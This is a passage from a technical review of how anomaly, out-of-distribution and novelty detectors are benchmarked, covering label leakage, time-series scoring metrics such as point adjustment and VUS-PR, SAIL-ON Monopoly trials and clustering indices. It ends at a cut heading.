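Bad labels explain at most part of the 11.5-point difference in maximum softmax probability. Images with larger semantic shifts are easier to detect, so the score would have risen even if every label had been right. Checking images by hand gives clearer evidence of the labels' effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that in some widely used test sets, more than half of the "new" images contained objects from known classes. When they removed these images, detectors' scores improved.

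One weakness of the distance measure is that it depends on how well CLIP separates meaning from style. Style can also inflate a detector's score. When Long and colleagues generated images in strong styles such as papercut, several detectors scored better as the style moved further from the training photographs.

### A familiar class labelled as new

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes a benchmark whose "new" class the model had already learned. He tested a detector on scanned documents, using memos as the new class because they resemble the other types. The detector switches off parts of the network in 25 different patterns, summarises the network's responses in 77 numbers, and flags documents whose responses are unlike those of known documents. Its AUROC was 0.326, meaning that in about two comparisons out of three it rated a memo as more familiar than a document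 from the known classes.

The detector's result was reasonable because the network had trained on memos, and those memos were still in the data that defined what was normal for the detector. Balachandran first replaced memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, and the AUROC rose to 0.936. Because advertisements might just be easier to detect, he then deleted memos from the training data, retrained the network with five random seeds, and tested memos again. The average AUROC was 0.911. A plain Mahalanobis detector improved from 0.555 to 0.937 on memos.

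In the original result, a simple linear classifier given the labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly, while every detector without labels did badly. Balachandran turned this odd gap into a warning rule that flags a suspected leak when the classifier with labels reaches an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the best detector without them stays below 0.65. In 52 tests on image classifiers, the rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

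These rates are rough because the 52 tests share only four trained networks. When Balachandran applied the rule to the network's ordinary features in the original memo case, it caught the leak in only two of five runs. A better check is to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and see whether the score jumps. In the 20 leaked cases, removing the class raised the best detector's AUROC from between 0.25 and 0.78 to between 0.81 and 1.00.

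This mistake seems to be absent from standard image benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 common pairs of datasets, and the rule fired only for a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the new data. The network had not trained on CIFAR-10, so he attributes the alarm to the similarity of the two datasets. Ascárate and colleagues' class-overlap measure separated leaked from clean cases no better than chance, because it detects classes that mix with one another and the leaked classes formed separate groups.

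Correcting the leak did not make every new class detectable. In a collection of newsgroup posts, Balachandran held out a group about Macintosh hardware from the start. Three detectors that used no labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60, but a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.88. The posts contained enough information to separate the new class, but the detectors could not tell which information was relevant without labels.

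### Label blindness

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that in some circumstances a detector trained without class labels cannot find a new class at all. Such detectors learn from a substitute task instead, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated.

The theorem uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero if the two are independent. The theorem has four conditions:

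1. The input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. The substitute task y₁ depends on x₁ alone.
3. The network's internal representation z keeps everything needed for y₁ and minimises L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁), where β sets how much the task counts against the cost of storing information.
4. The class labels y₂, and the choice of which classes are known, depend on x₂ alone.

Under these conditions I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the classes. The first term of L penalises all stored information, and the second rewards only information that helps with the substitute task. Information about x₂ doesn't help with that task, so the best representation leaves it out. Training only on the known classes doesn't change this, because selecting cases by x₂ gives no information about x₁, which is independent of it. The known and new classes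 are therefore indistinguishable in z, and no score computed from z can separate them better than chance.

As a rough example, a network trained on photographs of faces may learn nothing about expressions if it can do its substitute task using only the shape of the face. It would then miss a new expression however good its scoring rule was.

These conditions are strict, since real inputs rarely divide into two independent parts and real networks don't discard every irrelevant detail. Yang, Yu and Desell extend the result with Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error for predicting a label from limited information. With seven equally common expressions, the error rate is at least 6/7 when there is no information, the same as for guessing, and it stays high when there is only a little. The problem may not arise at all for novel inputs that are very different from the familiar ones, because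 an aeroplane differs from a face in many ways unrelated to expression.

They therefore built a benchmark, Adjacent OOD, in which the known and new inputs overlap as much as possible. It takes one dataset, randomly holds out 25% of the classes as new, and repeats the test with three random splits. The table shows the average AUROC for some of the methods they tested on facial expressions, car models and food dishes.

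| Method | Training | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | With class labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR with nearest neighbours | Matching altered copies of an image | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Rotation with nearest neighbours | Predicting rotation | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion (LPIPS) | Filling in missing parts of an image | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN (ATD) | Images with captions | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

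The methods that used neither labels nor captions were near chance, except for SimCLR on food. CLIPN's results also fit the explanation, because its training captions often named dishes and makes of car, but images that came with the word "angry" included fists as well as faces. The low scores alone don't show that label blindness caused them, because telling one model of car from another is hard for other reasons, especially in images of 64 by 64 pixels.

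Using labels solved only part of the problem. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known images, maximum softmax probability also accepted 81% to 89% of the new ones.

How much this matters depends on which new classes can appear. A dataset of diseases collected today cannot contain a disease that emerges next year, and the new disease may look much like an old one. A dataset of Second World War aircraft does not have this problem, because the set of aircraft is fixed.

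### Do these detectors measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that even a classifier trained with labels is the wrong basis for detecting novelty. Their argument has five premises:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier trained only on known classes learns the features that separate those classes from one another. It has no reason to learn others.
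3. Detectors built on that classifier measure how unusual its features are, or how unsure it is about which known class to choose.
4. Neither quantity is the same as novelty. A known input can be ambiguous, and a new one can have ordinary features or get a confident label.
5. Larger models, more data and the usual repairs do not remove this mismatch.

They conclude that these detectors make errors that no better scoring rule can correct.

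A small experiment illustrates the second premise. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. With dogs as the new class, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats and their features overlapped.

Ambiguity causes errors in the other direction. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes a classifier unsure of the label even though they are ordinary training material. Confidence-based detectors separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and several test sets, on average more than 60% of new-class images were accepted as known at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images.

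To estimate how much error is unavoidable, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both the known and the new features, though a real detector would not have both. With the largest model, even this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test of near novelty. Calling this shortfall irreducible, as they do, is too strong because a more flexible classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses.

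Their evidence about irrelevant features is more convincing. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of new classes made the detector worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing the new classes in advance.

The usual fixes have a similar weakness. One is to add an "other" class during training. A classifier trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as new but not hamsters and mice.

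Another option is to drop the classifier and estimate the density of the known data directly, flagging values with low density as new. However, a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Suppose known values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the known data assigns low density to values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 assigns lower density to larger values, and it reaches about 0.92 because new values tend to be larger than known ones.

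The best reply is that a classifier does learn only what separates its classes, and that this limits which novelties it can detect. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, derive this limit for a linear classifier. The differences between the centres of the known classes span a space S. After training, the classifier responds only to changes within S, so it can detect a new class that differs from the known ones within S but not one that differs only outside it. They extend the idea to non-linear networks under further assumptions.

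On this view, an unseen breed of dog is a fair test for a classifier that had to learn many breeds from ImageNet-1K, but not for one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single dog class. The detector is then useful within a known range, and a benchmark should stay within it.

This is a good defence of using such detectors when users know what kinds of novelty are likely, but not of using them to look for anything unexpected, because users cannot stop new inputs from falling outside S. A benchmark containing only detectable classes would also hide the failures that worry Li, Lu and colleagues. Their argument therefore shows that a classifier cannot serve as a general detector of novelty, but not that confidence scores are useless.

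### New classes or the model's own errors

Many people who use a classifier need to know whether to trust its answer, not whether the input is new. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that the stated purpose of OOD detection research is often to meet this need, but the tests use an outlier label, which records whether a case comes from outside the training distribution. The stated purpose calls for a failure label, which records whether the classifier got the case wrong.

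The difference is easy to see with a classifier that knows only apes and bears:

| Image | Classifier's answer | Right decision by outlier label | Right decision by failure label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bear | Bear | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary bear | Ape | Accept | Reject |
| Ape of an unfamiliar breed | Ape | Disputed | Accept |
| Ape of an unfamiliar breed | Bear | Disputed | Reject |
| Meerkat | Ape or bear | Reject | Reject |

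The two labels match for the meerkat, because any answer from this classifier would be wrong, but differ for the misclassified bear. Under the outlier label, a detector gets credit for not flagging that error. Jaeger and colleagues think it is unrealistic, for most applications, to assume that only new classes cause errors.

Some detectors change the classifier, which makes error detection harder to measure. If a new training method adds errors that are easy to spot, the AUROC for detecting errors may go up even though the classifier has become worse for users. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which accounts for both accuracy and ranking. The evaluator accepts cases from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the accepted cases at each step, and averages these rates.

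Suppose a classifier makes five predictions that are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, in order from most to least confident. The error rates among the top one, two, three, four and five predictions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.20. If both errors came last, the average would be 0.13. A lower average is better, and a classifier can achieve one by making fewer errors or by being less confident in the predictions it gets wrong.

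Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research areas on tissue slides, wildlife photographs, corrupted images and new classes. Maximum softmax probability performed best overall, ahead of more elaborate methods that their inventors had tested on narrower tasks. Later work has supported the distinction between detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and detecting a classifier's errors. *TrustLoRA* and other studies of failure detection make a similar distinction, and *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found OOD methods poorly suited to detecting errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites further studies with the same result.

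Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, respond by keeping both targets and scoring each separately. Their system accepts a prediction only if the input scores high enough for familiarity and the label scores high enough for reliability. They calculate precision and recall for correct, accepted predictions. Suppose a system receives 100 images from known classes and 50 from new ones, and accepts 90, of which 76 are from known classes and have the right label. Its precision is 76/90, its recall is 76/100, and its F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.80.

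Scoring novelty detection and error ranking together can reverse a comparison between classifiers. A training technique called CutMix made a classifier of everyday objects better at detecting handwritten digits as novel but worse at ranking its own errors, and the joint score favoured ordinary training. Adding a separate novelty score helped when the novel inputs were very different from the training data but made little difference when they were similar, which is the harder case in the other studies too.

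The reported F1 scores are optimistic, however, because Li, Sha and colleagues use the pair of thresholds that gives the best F1 on the test data, while someone deploying a classifier has to choose thresholds before the new classes appear. Choosing thresholds this way also means that using two scores can never give a lower F1 than using one, because the evaluator can set either threshold low enough to have no effect.

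When people act on a classifier's answers, it is better to test whether a detector finds the classifier's errors, including those caused by new classes. Jaeger and colleagues accept that the outlier label suits anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and so no errors to find. It also suits a search for discoveries. A biologist looking for an unrecorded species wants to see unfamiliar animals and has little use for blurred photographs of deer that the classifier mistook for elk.

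## Labels on events in time

An anomaly in a time series, such as readings from a pump or a heart monitor, has a start and an end, so annotators label intervals rather than separate items such as payments or photographs. Every time step within a labelled interval counts as anomalous and every other step as normal, and the evaluator calculates precision and recall over the individual steps.

Scores that count each time step separately can differ a lot from an operator's opinion of the detector. Suppose a pump fault lasts from step 500 to step 599. A single alarm at step 500 has a recall of only 1%, because it misses the other 99 steps, but it may be all the operator needs. An alarm at step 599 has the same recall and may come too late to prevent damage. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, give the example of a weakening pump that causes an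 anomaly on each of ten days. Two detectors find one anomaly each, but the detector that finds the first anomaly saves ten batches, while the detector that finds the last saves a single batch.

The edges of an interval are also uncertain. A detector that examines windows of 100 steps has to assign each window's score to one step. If one detector uses the first step and another uses the last, the same finding can fall inside the labelled interval for one and outside it for the other. Labels on the steps of language-model agents raise similar problems.

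### Four flaws in the classic benchmarks

Wu and Keogh examined the collections that most papers relied on: those from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA, and a set of server measurements called OMNI. They concluded that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

One flaw is that many cases are trivial, which Wu and Keogh define as solvable with a single line of code that uses only basic functions such as the mean or the maximum. Their general rule for the Yahoo data flags a step t when the jump from the previous value is large compared with nearby jumps:

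|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u·mₜ + c·sₜ + b

Here mₜ and sₜ are the moving average and standard deviation of the jumps, u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. This rule, or a version that keeps the sign of the jump, solved 316 (86%) of the 367 Yahoo series. Wu and Keogh searched for settings that worked on each series, so an automatic detector might not do as well. But if a simple threshold on jumps can isolate an anomaly, detecting it is weak evidence that a complicated neural network is worth using.

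Another flaw is that the anomalies are unrealistically dense. In three NASA series, a single labelled anomaly takes up more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others it takes up at least a third. One of the server series has 21 separate anomalies in a short stretch. A detector that assumes anomalies are rare will do badly on such data, although the assumption is reasonable in most applications.

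Mislabelling is the most serious flaw for anyone who wants to find unknown anomalies. In the test data for NASA's G-1 series, from the Mars Science Laboratory mission, a reading that normally fluctuates freezes at a constant value three times. The annotators labelled one of these stretches as the only anomaly in the series, although the other two look almost identical. A detector that finds all three therefore gets two false alarms, while one that finds only the labelled stretch gets a perfect score. Wu and Keogh accept that the annotators may have known of a difference between the stretches, but the accompanying documents don't describe one.

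Wu and Keogh found a similar problem in Numenta's record of demand for New York taxis. The record has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard, but they identified at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much. These included Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector could find several of these unlabelled events and still have no true positives.

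The last flaw is position bias. Engineers often record a machine until it breaks, so the anomalies tend to come near the end of the recording. On such data, a program that always flags the last step has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with 250 series that each contain exactly one labelled anomaly. A detector returns the most likely location in each series, and its score is the share of locations that are correct. Wu and Keogh confirmed some anomalies with a second recording, such as a subtle change in a pulse signal that they confirmed by finding an abnormal heartbeat in a simultaneous electrocardiogram. They planted others, such as a single left-foot step in a recording of the right foot of somebody with a limp, which nine out of ten volunteers could find by eye.

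This design removes most arguments about scoring, but it lets a detector run on the premise that there is something to find. It cannot measure how often a detector raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, which Wu and Keogh say should be tested separately. Liu and Paparrizos (2024) object in *The Elephant in the Room* that real recordings usually contain several anomalies and that the archive labels only the most prominent one. If so, some of its series have the same kind of labelling error as G-1.

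### Point adjustment

For years, researchers mainly handled interval labels with point adjustment, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. If a detector flags any step of a labelled interval, the evaluator counts the whole interval as flagged before calculating precision, recall and F1. The reasoning was that one alert during a fault is enough for someone to act.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps with one anomaly of 100 steps, and a detector flags 1% of all steps at random. The chance that it flags at least one step of the anomaly is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If it flags 100 steps, with one hit and 99 false alarms, point adjustment has the following effect:

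| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous steps flagged | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Anomalous steps missed | 99 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

An operator would still have to check 100 alarms to find the one that matters. Longer anomalies make the problem worse. If the anomaly lasts 500 steps, the random detector hits it more than 99% of the time. With five hits and 95 false alarms, its adjusted F1 is 0.91.

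In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically that random scores can bring the adjusted F1 close to 1 when anomalies are long, and those in the usual benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 steps. In their experiments, random scores beat most of the leading methods after adjustment. Some papers had reported only the adjusted score, so their readers could not tell whether a method did better than chance.

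Kim and colleagues found that even without the adjustment, the published methods had F1 scores comparable to that of an untrained neural network. The untrained network's output is close to zero whatever the input, so its anomaly score, the difference between input and output, is large whenever the readings are large. That a crude test for high readings did about as well as the trained methods fits Wu and Keogh's complaint about trivial cases.

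Unadjusted F1 can also underrate a good detector. In a dataset from a water-treatment testbed, labels cover the whole period of an attack, even though some readings within it look normal. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called PA%K, which adjusts an interval only if the detector flags more than K% of its steps. With K at 20, the score of the random detector above is not adjusted, and its F1 stays at 0.01.

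### Replacement measures

Besides PA%K, researchers have proposed several ways to score alarms against intervals. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a delay limit, and Liu and Paparrizos compare the other three measures in this table.

| Measure | How it scores alarms |
|---|---|
| Point adjustment with a delay limit | Credits an interval only if an alarm comes within its first k steps |
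| Range-based F1 | Considers whether alarms find the interval, how much they cover and whether the coverage is fragmented |
| Affiliation F1 | Measures how close in time alarms and labelled intervals are |
| VUS-PR | Combines precision-recall curves over a range of tolerance margins around each interval |

VUS-PR is the volume under the surface (VUS) formed by repeating the precision-recall curve for wider and wider margins. It needs no fixed alarm threshold or single choice of margin. It tolerates small timing errors but gives no special credit for an early alarm. The delay limit is better when a late alarm is useless, but it requires knowing the longest useful delay. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) describes a more gradual version, in which the credit depends on how quickly the detector finds the interval.

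Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether detectors with no skill could get good scores. He generated random numbers and other uninformative signals for the 250 UCR series and counted how often they reached 90% of the best score from six real detectors. A single random attempt reached that level on 11% of the series under affiliation F1 and on at most 2% under PA%K and VUS-PR.

The results changed when Lyu kept the best of several attempts, as a researcher might do by trying different random seeds and reporting the best one. With three attempts, random alarms could get a misleadingly high affiliation F1 on a quarter of the series. With 41 attempts, this was possible on 98% of the series for affiliation F1 and 60% for VUS-ROC, which uses AUROC in place of precision and recall, but only 8% for VUS-PR. The AUROC of random alarms varies widely around 0.5 when there is only one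 event to find, so repeated attempts eventually produce a high one. Their precision stays close to the anomaly's prevalence, which had a median of 0.34% in these series, so luck has little effect on VUS-PR.

The figures for 41 attempts overstate what seed selection usually achieves, because Lyu chose the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who must use one seed for the whole benchmark gains much less, since good and bad luck on different series tend to cancel out. Even by VUS-PR, the best of 41 attempts scored misleadingly well on 25% of the series in Numenta's data.

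### TSB-AD and its leaders

Liu and Paparrizos tried to fix both the data and the scoring in their TSB-AD benchmark. They started with 13 public datasets of single-sensor series and 20 of multi-sensor series, then created 13 more single-sensor datasets by extracting informative channels from the multi-sensor ones. Four annotators then removed the series that had the flaws Wu and Keogh had described.

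The annotators could not always tell by eye whether a label was right, so Liu and Paparrizos also ran detectors on the data. If at least one detector found the labelled anomaly, they took this as evidence that the label was right. If none did, the label might be wrong, the anomaly might be hard to find, or the series might lack the context needed to recognise it. They sometimes repaired a series by extending a label or keeping only the segments they trusted.

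They ended up with 1,070 series from 40 datasets, 870 single-sensor and 200 multi-sensor. They kept 228 of the 250 UCR series, but only 28 of Numenta's 58 and 17 of the 58 in a collection called IOPS. They also kept 259 of the 367 Yahoo series that Wu and Keogh wanted to abandon. They don't think an easy case is necessarily a bad one, since users should know if an elaborate method fails on a trivial anomaly.

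Using detectors to check the labels makes the benchmark somewhat circular. When Liu and Paparrizos extracted single channels, they kept those on which existing detectors scored in the top 40% by every measure they used. As with OddBench, this probably leaves out hard anomalies, so a new method's ability to find them would add little to its score.

They chose VUS-PR as the main measure after testing ten. It was among the most stable when they shifted labels slightly in time. An alarm they constructed to end before the anomaly began had an affiliation F1 of 0.95 but a VUS-PR of only 0.13. Paparrizos helped invent VUS-PR, so Lyu's outside test is useful support. However, the tolerance margins can reward a detector whose anomaly score stays high over a broad stretch around the anomaly. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a nearest-neighbour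 detector's evaluation score on one Yahoo series fell from 0.541 to 0.253 when the margin adapted to the data.

Simple methods did best on the single-sensor series. The top method was Sub-PCA, which learns a few typical patterns from short windows of data and flags windows that these patterns reproduce badly. KShapeAD, which groups windows by shape, came second. Only three of the top 12 methods used neural networks. On the multi-sensor series, the top three were a convolutional network, a neural method called OmniAnomaly, and principal component analysis, a classical technique, though the paper's text and chart disagree about the order. Large models pretrained on many time series were good at finding single odd points but poor at finding longer anomalies.

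Newer entries have since changed the single-sensor ranking. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists the best leaderboard entry of each kind, and MMPAD has replaced Sub-PCA as the leading statistical method. According to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), MMPAD builds on the Matrix Profile, which compares each window with its closest match elsewhere in the series. The pretrained models on the list include CHARM and a fine-tuned TSPulse. Some of these models may have been trained on the test data. The training data of an earlier model, MOMENT, included anomaly-detection datasets.

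Detectors still score far from perfect on the multi-sensor series. *LEAP* (2026) collected published results, and the best average VUS-PR was 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The method with that score compares learned representations with a stored bank. The best deep forecasting method reached 0.41. The results come from different implementations and test conditions, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

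### Novelties injected partway through a trial

The tests described so far give the detector a recording that already contains the anomalies. Other tests put an AI agent in a simulated world and change that world while the agent is acting. The US defence research agency DARPA organised such tests in its SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), which defined a novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions, stated or unstated, in an agent's model of the world.

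A trial starts with a series of normal tasks. At some point the evaluators inject a novelty that remains until the end, and the agent has to notice it and adapt. The label is therefore an interval with an exact start, which avoids the kind of disagreement there is over NASA's frozen readings.

A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent reports the novelty after it begins and has raised no false alarm before. Detection delay is the time between the start of the novelty and the first correct alarm:

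delay = time of first correct alarm − time the novelty began

Suppose the evaluators run four trials of 100 games and introduce a novelty at game 40 in each. The agent raises its first alarm at game 42 in one trial, at game 70 in another and at game 12 in a third, and it raises no alarm in the fourth. It correctly detects the novelty in two of the four trials, or 50%, with delays of 2 and 30 games, an average of 16. Both figures are needed to judge a detector, because the average leaves out the trial with no alarm, and a detector that catches only obvious changes can therefore have a short average delay.

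Requiring no false alarms before the novelty is strict in a long trial. An agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game will fail this requirement in about 40% of trials in which the novelty begins after 50 games.

The starting point for the delay is also debatable. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues point out in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2025) that an agent may not encounter a novelty immediately. If the rent on one Monopoly property changes, a player who never lands there has no reason to notice. Measuring the delay from when the novelty is injected includes this waiting time, so it is more useful for judging the whole agent than for judging its detector.

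### The Monopoly results

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report how their agent did when an independent team tested it on Monopoly. In each trial the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents, and one hidden novelty appeared in one of the games and remained for the rest. The evaluators used three types of novelty:

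- Class novelties add new kinds of objects or actions, such as a new kind of property.
- Attribute novelties change a value, such as a rent or the mortgage rate.
- Representation novelties rearrange the game, for example by moving properties around the board or changing their colour sets.

The table gives the percentage of trials that were correctly detected, with the best competing team's result in brackets.

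| Type of novelty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 40% (20%) | 47% (20%) | 48% (24%) |
| Attribute | 90% (80%) | 90% (90%) | 75% (20%) |
| Representation | 52% (3%) | 32% (13%) | 32% (20%) |

The agent did best on attribute novelties, probably because it kept a record of expected values, such as rents and the odds of each dice roll, and compared them with the game. The simulator supplied some of these values directly, so the agent could detect a change without playing through its consequences. It had to infer others from the results of its actions, such as the price it got for selling a property.

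The evaluators' difficulty levels did not match how hard the novelties were to detect. The agent detected novelties labelled hard slightly more often than those labelled easy, although the gap could be due to chance. None of the three measures in this evaluation included detection delay. An agent that detected a rule change after two games got the same detection score as one that played 50 games before detecting it.

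### What hiding the novelty solves

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not tune their agent to the novelties in the test, because they did not know which ones the evaluators had prepared. This is an advantage over public benchmarks, where researchers can adjust a method until it recovers the labels. Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that even setting an alarm threshold by hand requires at least an implicit idea of what anomalies to expect. Their detector instead derives its threshold from the agent's learned model of the world, by comparing predictions made with and without the latest image and the agent's history.

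Although the novelty is hidden from the developers, the evaluators still plant it, so it is limited to what they can imagine and build. A SAIL-ON working group tried to broaden the range with a hierarchy of eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. The hierarchy helps evaluators avoid repeatedly testing the same sort of change.

The developers also know the normal rules of Monopoly and that each trial will contain one lasting change, so they can build an agent that monitors every rent and every die. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a real system may have no such list of things to monitor, and the behaviour may occur only once.

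Some novelties are also too easy to detect. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) tested agents in Angry Birds, a video game in which players launch birds from a slingshot to knock down structures. They designed each novelty so that the normal solution would stop working, because they mainly wanted to test whether agents could adapt. They acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to check whether its usual shot still works. They suggest separate detection trials in which the old solution still works.

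Detection scores also weight every novelty equally, whatever its effect on the agent. Before any novelty, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76% of its games. With hard representation novelties it won 82%, although it correctly detected only 32% of them. With hard class novelties it detected 48% but won 29% of its games, while the best competing team won 43%. Missing a representation novelty seems to have done this agent little harm, and detecting a class novelty was often not enough for it to win.

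## Comparing discovered clusters with labelled categories

Evaluators score a failure-clustering system by comparing its clusters with the labelled classes. The clusters come in no particular order, and there may be more or fewer of them than classes, so evaluators need a rule for deciding what counts as a match.

Suppose an AI agent that writes reports fails on 12 tasks. The labels record what the user saw, which was a missing report in six cases and a report with a wrong total in the other six. One system groups the failures by cause and finds four clusters of three. A contingency table counts how many failures with each label fall in each cluster.

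| Labelled class | Never tried to save | Save failed | Misread a figure | Used a wrong formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing report | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong total | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Another system groups the same failures by the type of file the agent was reading.

| Labelled class | Spreadsheet | PDF | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing report | 3 | 3 | 6 |
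| Wrong total | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Both groupings could help a developer. Grouping by cause separates failures that need different repairs. Grouping by file type shows that PDFs account for far more than their share of the failures, if they make up only a tenth of the agent's work.

### The adjusted Rand index

The Rand index is the share of pairs of items on which two groupings agree, either by putting both items together or keeping them apart. Twelve failures form 66 pairs. When the system groups by cause, 12 pairs share both a class and a cluster and 36 pairs share neither, so the Rand index is 48/66, or 0.73. Much of this agreement comes from pairs that are apart in both groupings, and when there are many groups, most pairs are apart anyway. Fränti (2026) warns in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?* that almost any reasonable clustering therefore gets a Rand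 index close to 1.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

- S is the number of pairs that share both a class and a cluster.
- E = A × B / T is the value of S expected by chance, where A is the number of pairs that share a class, B the number that share a cluster, and T the number of all pairs.
- M = (A + B) / 2 is an upper limit that S reaches only if the two groupings are identical.

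S, A and B can all be calculated from the contingency table, using the fact that n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Summing this formula over the cells gives S, summing it over the row totals gives A, and summing it over the column totals gives B.

| | Grouped by cause | Grouped by file type |
|---|---|---|
| A, pairs sharing a class | 30 | 30 |
| B, pairs sharing a cluster | 12 | 30 |
| S, pairs sharing both | 12 | 12 |
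| E, expected by chance | 5.45 | 13.64 |
| M, upper limit | 21 | 30 |
| ARI | 0.42 | −0.10 |

The clusters may still be useful despite both numbers. Grouping by cause never puts failures from two classes in the same cluster, and its ARI is only 0.42 because it divides the failures more finely than the labels do. If the labels recorded the cause, the same clusters would have an ARI of 1.

Grouping by file type has an ARI of −0.10, the lowest possible value for two classes of six and two clusters of six, because it splits each class in half. But dividing the 12 failures at random into two groups of six gives the same ARI about 43% of the time. The ARI therefore cannot distinguish a meaningful grouping by an unlabelled feature from a random one.

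### Mutual information and set matching

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. One common version is

NMI = I(C; K) / √(H(C) × H(K))

where I(C; K) is the mutual information between classes and clusters, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit and four equally common clusters have 2 bits. If the system groups by cause, knowing the cluster settles the class, so I is 1 bit and NMI is 1/√2, or 0.71. If it groups by file type, knowing the cluster gives no information about the class, and NMI is 0.

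Set matching compares each cluster with the class that best corresponds to it. Clustering accuracy is the share of items matched when clusters and classes are paired one to one to match as many items as possible. Purity assigns each cluster to its most common class, even if several clusters share a class.

| Measure | Grouped by cause | Grouped by file type |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | 0.42 | −0.10 |
| NMI | 0.71 | 0 |
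| Clustering accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Purity | 100% | 50% |

The two groupings get the same clustering accuracy, but grouping by cause gets a purity of 100%. Purity has a weakness, because putting each failure in its own cluster would also give 100%. The coverage score that Gupta and colleagues used on RoboFail has a similar weakness, because it does not penalise extra groups that match no expert failure mode.

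Tiffeau-Mayer (2026), in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off*, recommends reporting two numbers, since a single score can hide whether a system mixes classes or splits them. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes classes, and parsimony is 1 if no class is spread over several clusters:

homogeneity = 1 − H(C | K) / H(C)

parsimony = 1 − H(K | C) / (log N − H(C))

H(C | K) is the uncertainty about an item's class that remains when its cluster is known, H(K | C) is the reverse, and N is the number of items. In the example, both groupings have a parsimony of 0.61, because each divides every class equally between two clusters. Homogeneity is 1 for the grouping by cause and 0 for the grouping by file type. These two scores are more informative than the ARI, because they show that the groupings differ only in how much they mix classes.

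A cluster that mixes categories often takes a developer more work to fix than a category split across clusters. The developer can easily merge two clusters with similar descriptions, but has to reread the members of a mixed cluster to separate them.

### Biases of the indices

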